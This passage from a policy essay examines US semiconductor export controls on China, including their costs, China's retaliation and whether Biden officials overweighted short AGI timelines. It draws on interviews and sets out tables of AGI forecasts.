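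Triolo puts more weight on the costs of the controls. In The Cairo Review in 2025, he estimated the disruption to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected smaller research budgets to hold them back for a decade. This has not happened to Nvidia, whose annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because customers outside China wanted more chips than it could supply. McGuire argues that, because of this shortage, a chip sold to China is one that an American company cannot have. Equipment makers also still sell to China, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there. Triolo's estimate could still prove right in the long run if the controls help Chinese suppliers grow and those suppliers then compete abroad, as Khan feared.

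Triolo has a stronger case that the controls provoked retaliation. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Triolo also attributes China's 2025 limits on rare earths to the controls, but Beijing imposed those in April, just after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls were at most part of the reason. He also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to decisive AI built on Taiwanese chips. Nothing so far supports this, but the harm would be great enough for the risk to matter even at a low probability.

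### Evidence that would settle the counterfactual

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would have to compare China's actual progress with the progress it would have made without them. That comparison requires three estimates, each of which is incomplete.

The first question is how much more compute Chinese developers would have had. The 3.4 million chips requested are a starting point for an estimate, but companies may ask for more than they expect to get, and Beijing might have limited purchases anyway. Researchers would need orders and budgets from before October 2022 and a count of the chips Chinese companies now own or rent, including those obtained illegally. Nvidia's tracking tool covers only about 100,000 chips, none of them smuggled.

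The conversion table above gives a rough estimate of how much further Chinese laboratories would have got with the extra chips. If they would have had five times the compute for their largest training runs without the controls, the controls set them back 7 to 12 months. Internal records of runs that laboratories delayed, shrank or abandoned for lack of chips would allow a better estimate.

The third estimate concerns Chinese chipmaking. If the controls brought forward Chinese investment, some of the gain from them today will be lost later. Huawei's and SMIC's production plans from before the controls would help show how much the two companies changed course, as would the share of their sales that goes to customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia.

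The H200 sales have accidentally created a rough experiment. BIS cleared only some Chinese companies to buy the chips, and Nvidia delivered a limited number over a few months before stopping. If the models of companies that received chips improve faster over the next year than those of similar companies that didn't, compute was holding them back, and the size of the difference would indicate how much. The comparison would be imperfect, because the companies that got licenses include some of the richest in China and the others could still rent or smuggle chips. It would also require BIS to publish how many chips each company received, and the licensing data released in November end in May, before most of the deliveries.

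## Whether the theory led officials to overweight short timelines

Some critics accept that chips matter for AI but think Biden officials misjudged how soon AI would become extremely powerful. They argue that the compute-centric theory led officials to believe AGI was only a few years away, and that officials therefore made large sacrifices to keep China from reaching it first. This charge combines four claims: officials expected AGI soon, the theory caused them to expect it, they made different decisions as a result, and the evidence at the time did not justify the expectation. An official could have expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to compute, or could have expected it soon but chosen a policy that made sense even if AGI was further away.

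### What officials expected

The Carnegie Endowment study is the main source for the idea that officials were trying to win a race to AGI, but its sentence about that race cites no interview. The study also describes a broader belief, based on interviews. Former White House officials recalled thinking that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to revolutions that would disproportionately benefit whichever countries mastered them first. The study attributes the administration's talk of a "decisive decade" largely to this belief. Officials did not think victory was guaranteed, but they thought defeat would be disastrous and that the United States could keep its lead more easily if it acted early.

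Anyone who believed this had a reason to hurry, but the belief was about great changes in three technologies over roughly ten years. An official could hold it without expecting a machine to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. The interviews also date from September 2025, when people in Washington talked about AGI far more than they had in 2021.

Sullivan himself was talking in terms of a race by then. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in the summer of 2025, he said he wanted the United States to develop AGI first and that denying China advanced chips helped. The Carnegie Endowment study lists Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire in its acknowledgments, so its phrase may accurately reflect how former officials talked that year.

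However, Sullivan would not predict a date. He called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, and said he had taken it very seriously in office. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said that seeing language models demonstrated early in his time as national security adviser had impressed him more than hearing them described, but he did not say the demonstrations had led him to expect AGI.

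McGuire's account supports the critics more. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the group's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that AI would get "really good really fast", so a system that seemed only passable might soon be excellent. The group imagined models that could think as well as people, at least at some specialized tasks, and that could manage military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders and give their owner an advantage in cyberspace. But McGuire also remembers thinking that continued scaling was far from guaranteed, and he gave no date for any of this.

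Buchanan told Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the administration had been laying foundations for something that would not arrive during its time in office. For an official who started in January 2021, that would have meant a wait of at least four years.

Only Chhabra gave a numerical timeline. On September 4, 2025, when he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, he told ChinaTalk that "our perspective", meaning Anthropic's, was that transformative capabilities would appear over the next three years. He advised listeners to discount this, then asked what would follow if they thought it more likely than not, "or 60% or 70%". He was speaking almost three years after the chip rule, and ChatGPT and reasoning models had provided evidence that nobody had when the rule was issued. "Transformative capabilities" is also a looser term than AGI. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what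 he believed in the White House.

In the same ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider asked how much a small probability of science-fiction outcomes had influenced policy in the past. Chhabra replied that Anthropic's engineers now used its coding model for about 90% of their tasks, then described current cyber risks, without answering the question about past policy.

### Where the officials went next

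Chhabra's employer lobbies for chip controls, and customers and investors value its models partly because they expect much better ones soon. Buchanan teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies and told ChinaTalk that he also does some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. McGuire became a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Sullivan became a professor at Harvard. Matheny left the White House to run RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government.

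The jobs that officials took after leaving government matter for how to read their recollections, though they do not prove that a company shaped the policy of 2022. Chhabra and Buchanan both have ties to Anthropic, which could give them a reason to say that transformative AI is near. They also both defend the controls, which could give them a reason to say that the controls never depended on AGI, because then AGI's late arrival could not discredit the controls.

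Paul Triolo, the critic who has argued in most detail that the theory led officials to overweight short timelines, also has professional interests. He works for DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on doing business in China.

### From a scaling law to a date

A scaling law can't be used to date AGI without further assumptions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which was a major donor to CSET, supplied such assumptions in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train TAI from several comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to estimate when a developer could pay for that much compute.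 Her median estimate was around 2050.

Cotra made the best-known attempt to predict from compute when transformative AI would arrive, and she belonged to the network that critics hold responsible for American policy. When Buchanan and his colleagues took office, her median forecast was nearly thirty years away. An official could therefore believe firmly that compute drove AI and still expect AGI to be decades away. Cotra later shortened her forecast. In August 2022, two months before the chip rule, she moved her median to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 15%.

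The idea that the first country to reach AGI would win everything also has separate origins. In The Cairo Review, Triolo traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Triolo notes that Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to pull far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's compute. On Bostrom's view, a government has little reason to concentrate on chips.

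People who accept the compute-centric theory often expect short timelines too, particularly those who run AI laboratories. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many of these leaders believe scaling laws will continue to hold, and that if they do, superintelligence could be three to five years away. That conclusion also assumes that models will become superintelligent at a scale developers can reach in that time.

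The NSC's technology staff informally consulted the leading AI laboratories before the export controls, so they may have heard both the compute-centric theory and short timelines from the same people. If so, the laboratories' influence would better explain any short timelines in the White House than the theory would. But no public document describes what the laboratories told officials about timelines.

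### Whether AGI was needed to justify the controls

Triolo argues that the designers of American policy focused on a hypothetical decisive advantage with "only speculative timing and implications". In his essay for The Cairo Review, he says they almost never acknowledged how AI could benefit Chinese society in areas such as healthcare and climate science. He also thinks they consulted too few people who understood China's development and the chip industry's supply chains and plans.

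The complaint about narrow consultation fits what former officials say about a small group working in relative secrecy. But much of Triolo's essay concerns Washington in 2025, when AI companies and officials openly discussed a race to AGI. For 2022, he relies mainly on a Sullivan speech that linked advanced computing to national security. An official could make that link because of codebreaking or missile design.

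Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said he would never advise a country to stake its entire future on superintelligence or to give up preeminence in AI. His argument that the controls are justified without AGI assumptions is weaker than it sounds, because Chhabra has conceded that they would hardly affect weapons modeling, one of the public reasons for them.

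The controls have a better justification that still doesn't require AGI. A model that finds software flaws faster than human experts, or plans supply convoys better, would help an army even if it were useless at most other work. Such systems need many chips and could come from commercial companies. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States has no practical way to sell chips to Chinese companies for one purpose and withhold them for another, because those companies have deep ties to the Chinese military.

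Triolo denies this and describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. That disagreement could be settled without knowing when AGI will arrive. If Sullivan is right about the companies, he has a case for some chip controls even if AGI is fifty years away.

The rationale for the controls also seems to have changed. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, complained that supporters had first wanted to deny China specific military uses, then the ability to build frontier models, and finally the ability to run as many AI agents as America could. Sullivan replied that the original purpose was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use against the United States, but agreed that language models had made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". Chhabra remembers language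 models as a major focus from the start. Both may be right, since Chhabra's staff specialized in technology while Sullivan was also dealing with a war in Europe.

### Three arrival dates

Short timelines would not have been a straightforward reason for chip controls, because how much the controls help depends on when powerful AI arrives. The controls take time to have an effect, and China can eventually replace the chips it has lost.

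Suppose the United States imposes controls in 2022, when both countries have the same amount of compute for their largest training runs. Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips keep China level until 2025. For the next five years, American compute grows fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold. After 2030, new Chinese factories close the gap as fast as it opened, eliminating it by 2035. These dates and the Chinese growth rate are invented for the example.

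| Powerful AI arrives in | American advantage in compute | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | None |
| 2030 | 13 times | 19 months |
| 2036 | None | None |

For 2030, the advantage is (5 ÷ 3)⁵, or about 13, which gives the same 19-month lag as the earlier example of slowed Chinese growth.

The controls help only if powerful AI arrives while China is short of chips. If it had arrived in 2024, they would have cost American companies sales without slowing anybody down. If it arrives in 2036, they might even do harm, because they may have led China to build its chip industry sooner.

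An official who is unsure of the date can weight the rows by probability. Giving 2024 a 60% chance, 2030 a 30% chance and 2036 a 10% chance produces an expected lead of 0.3 × 19, or just under 6 months. Giving the same dates 10%, 60% and 30% produces more than 11 months, so an official with the shorter timeline has only about half as much to gain from the controls.

Labenz told Sullivan that controls could limit Chinese AI if AGI arrived within a few years, but that he was less sure they could if AGI had not arrived by 2030. He pointed out that China had built a hospital in eight days and said it might be able to build a chip industry in five years.

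Triolo notes that some supporters of the controls now say a clear advantage may take a decade to appear. By then, he expects AGI to be close or already here and the Chinese chip industry to have advanced greatly. In mid-2025 he also thought that both countries had enough compute for at least two more generations of models. If he was right, China's shortage had not yet begun to matter much, and the controls would have done little about an AGI that arrived in 2026.

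Supporters can reply that a government can start the shortage earlier by closing loopholes. In the example, if the Chinese slowdown had begun in 2023 and powerful AI had arrived in 2024, China would have been about four months behind at that point. Anyone who expected AGI very soon should therefore have cared most about chips already on the market and rented computing power. Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly, because China can keep using the machines and chips it already has.

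The October 2022 rule covered both chips and the machines used to make them, so its scope doesn't show when officials expected AGI. They went beyond Khan's advice by barring most sales of the best chips, as officials who expected AGI soon would have done. But officials who believed in scaling and had no view about AGI would have done the same, because Chinese companies needed the best chips to scale.

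By 2025 Chhabra's argument depended more on when powerful AI would arrive. He had accepted that China would eventually make its own chips, so the controls were worth having only if the "window" before then mattered. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic thought transformative capabilities were probably less than three years away. In the example, if powerful AI arrived in 2028, China would be 11 months behind. His case for strict controls is weaker if China can make its own chips before such capabilities arrive.

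### Forecasts then and now

Whether officials expected too much depends on what informed people thought at the time. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2059. In the autumn of 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts and its academic partners asked 2,778 researchers the same question. The combined forecast was then a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

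These answers were not very stable. The date moved by twelve years between two surveys about a year apart. When the 2023 survey asked some researchers about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

In 2026 forecasters still disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute that June, reported a median date of 2050 from the institute's panel of AI experts, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can submit a prediction, the date in July was October 2032.

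| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 |
| Cotra | 2022 | AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
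| Metaculus | 2026 | Someone develops a "general AI system" that passes a set of tests | 2032 |

The questions in the table differ, so it does not show a single trend, but it gives a rough standard for judging an official's views in October 2022. Treating AGI by 2030 as a real possibility was reasonable, since Cotra gave something similar a 15% chance. Believing it was more likely than not would have gone far beyond what most researchers thought, and the public record does not show that any of the officials believed this at the time.

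AI has since improved very quickly by at least one measure. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software and research tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its estimate rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a roughly 200-fold increase in three years. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

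These results support the expectation McGuire describes, that mediocre systems would quickly become very good. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can usually check, while many jobs involve unclear instructions, other people and unwritten knowledge. A model that fails half the time also needs close supervision.

### How fast capability becomes power

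Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of AGI are a poor guide to when AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products across society. Each stage has its own obstacles, so a model can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. They expect the transformation to take decades.

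Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work to suit small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to test a system carefully before relying on it.

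If they are right, a country that reaches some level of AI a year before its rival will not gain a decisive advantage, because neither can fully use the technology within a year. That would remove the most urgent reason for the controls. They also count export controls on hardware among "nonproliferation" policies, which they think are hard to enforce. They would rather governments made society more resilient to misuse.

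Buchanan agrees with them about adoption more than his critics might expect. He also used the example of factories that had to be redesigned for electricity, and he urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to redesign themselves for AI. He told ChinaTalk that his greatest fear was a repeat of what happened with the tank. The British and French invented it during the First World War, but the Germans worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe in the Second. That example is hard to reconcile with the view that whoever builds AGI first wins. But Buchanan's case for a large lead in compute still holds if adoption takes years, because the lead would give American agencies time to adapt.

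Cyberattacks may be an exception to slow adoption. Chhabra said Anthropic had a demonstration suggesting that an attacker could repeat the Equifax breach, a 2017 theft of personal data on about 147 million Americans, for less than 50 cents' worth of model use. A hostile government would need only a small team for such attacks and would not have to wait for the rest of its economy to adopt AI. However, the figure comes from a company that benefits when governments take AI seriously, and repeating a known breach is easier than devising a new attack. Buchanan thinks the same abilities could eventually favor defenders, who could find flaws before releasing software, but he expects a difficult transition first.

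### Whether officials acted too slowly

If officials thought AGI was close, they often did not act like it. They took more than 20 months to issue the first rule and planned to update it about once a year. That schedule suits a long rivalry better than a race that could end in a few years. They left high-bandwidth memory unrestricted until December 2024 and waited until their last week in office to control the weights of advanced models.

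Officials were slow to use the technology as well. In October 2024, with three months left in his term, Biden signed the memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Labenz told Sullivan he had heard that White House staff still had no approved chatbot and did their AI research at home on their own computers. Sullivan acknowledged the "disconnect" and said he had used such tools much less as national security adviser than afterward.

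The administration may have moved slowly because most officials did not expect AGI soon, or because the small group around Chhabra and Buchanan wanted to move faster but could not persuade the rest of the government. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he always favored aggressive action but that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance other concerns. He also thought it fair that officials had to run "a gauntlet" of objections before cutting off a country as large as China from such an important technology. The slow pace is therefore good evidence about the administration as a whole but weaker evidence about what the group believed.

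The two charges can both be true if they concern different decisions. Officials may have banned chip sales before they had good evidence that scaling would continue, and also done too little to enforce the ban or prepare their own agencies for powerful AI. The second failure would matter even if timelines are long, because smuggled chips and slow adoption weaken the policy whenever powerful AI arrives.

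### Planning without a date

Sullivan says he never settled on a date for AGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that some very smart people expected it soon and others thought it could take a long time, so he planned on the basis that it might come soon. He kept asking people about timelines after leaving office. When forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly reach superintelligence, he shared it widely and asked technologists whether it was right. Some called it entirely credible and others were more doubtful.

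He described his method as linear and a little boring. He divides the effects of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions, then looks for specific risks and opportunities that the government can act on. He focuses mostly on the first three areas because he finds the existential questions too hard to answer for now. He thinks the government will be better prepared for an extreme scenario if it has already dealt with problems such as cyberattacks and job losses.

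Labenz objected that this order of work assumes there will be enough time. If *AI 2027* were right, a government that began with the familiar problems could run out of time before it reached the most dangerous ones. Sullivan did not deny that this could happen in 2027. He replied that detailed work on present risks would still produce policy tools and closer ties between Washington and the AI companies, which would be useful in a crisis.

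His approach also does not help an official decide how much to spend on preventing or preparing for a "distinct possibility". A 5% chance of AGI within five years might justify better monitoring of chip sales, while a 50% chance might justify a serious quarrel with allies. Without even a rough probability, an official cannot judge when a control does more harm than good. The goal Sullivan announced in 2022, "as large of a lead as possible", has the same weakness.

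He has since tried to make the method more systematic. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) set out eight possible "worlds" and argue that strategy should allow for several of them rather than bet everything on one. They write that people who want to concentrate on frontier research assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

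Chip controls can pass this test only if officials are willing to change them. A government that took several possible futures seriously would decide in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or relax the rules. The Biden administration planned to revise its thresholds as chips improved, but its officials have not described any result that would have led them to loosen the controls. The essay appeared a year after Sullivan left office, so it cannot show that he reasoned this way in 2022. The best evidence is the Situation Room exercise he organized that year, which treated AGI as one possible outcome of an AI arms race with China.
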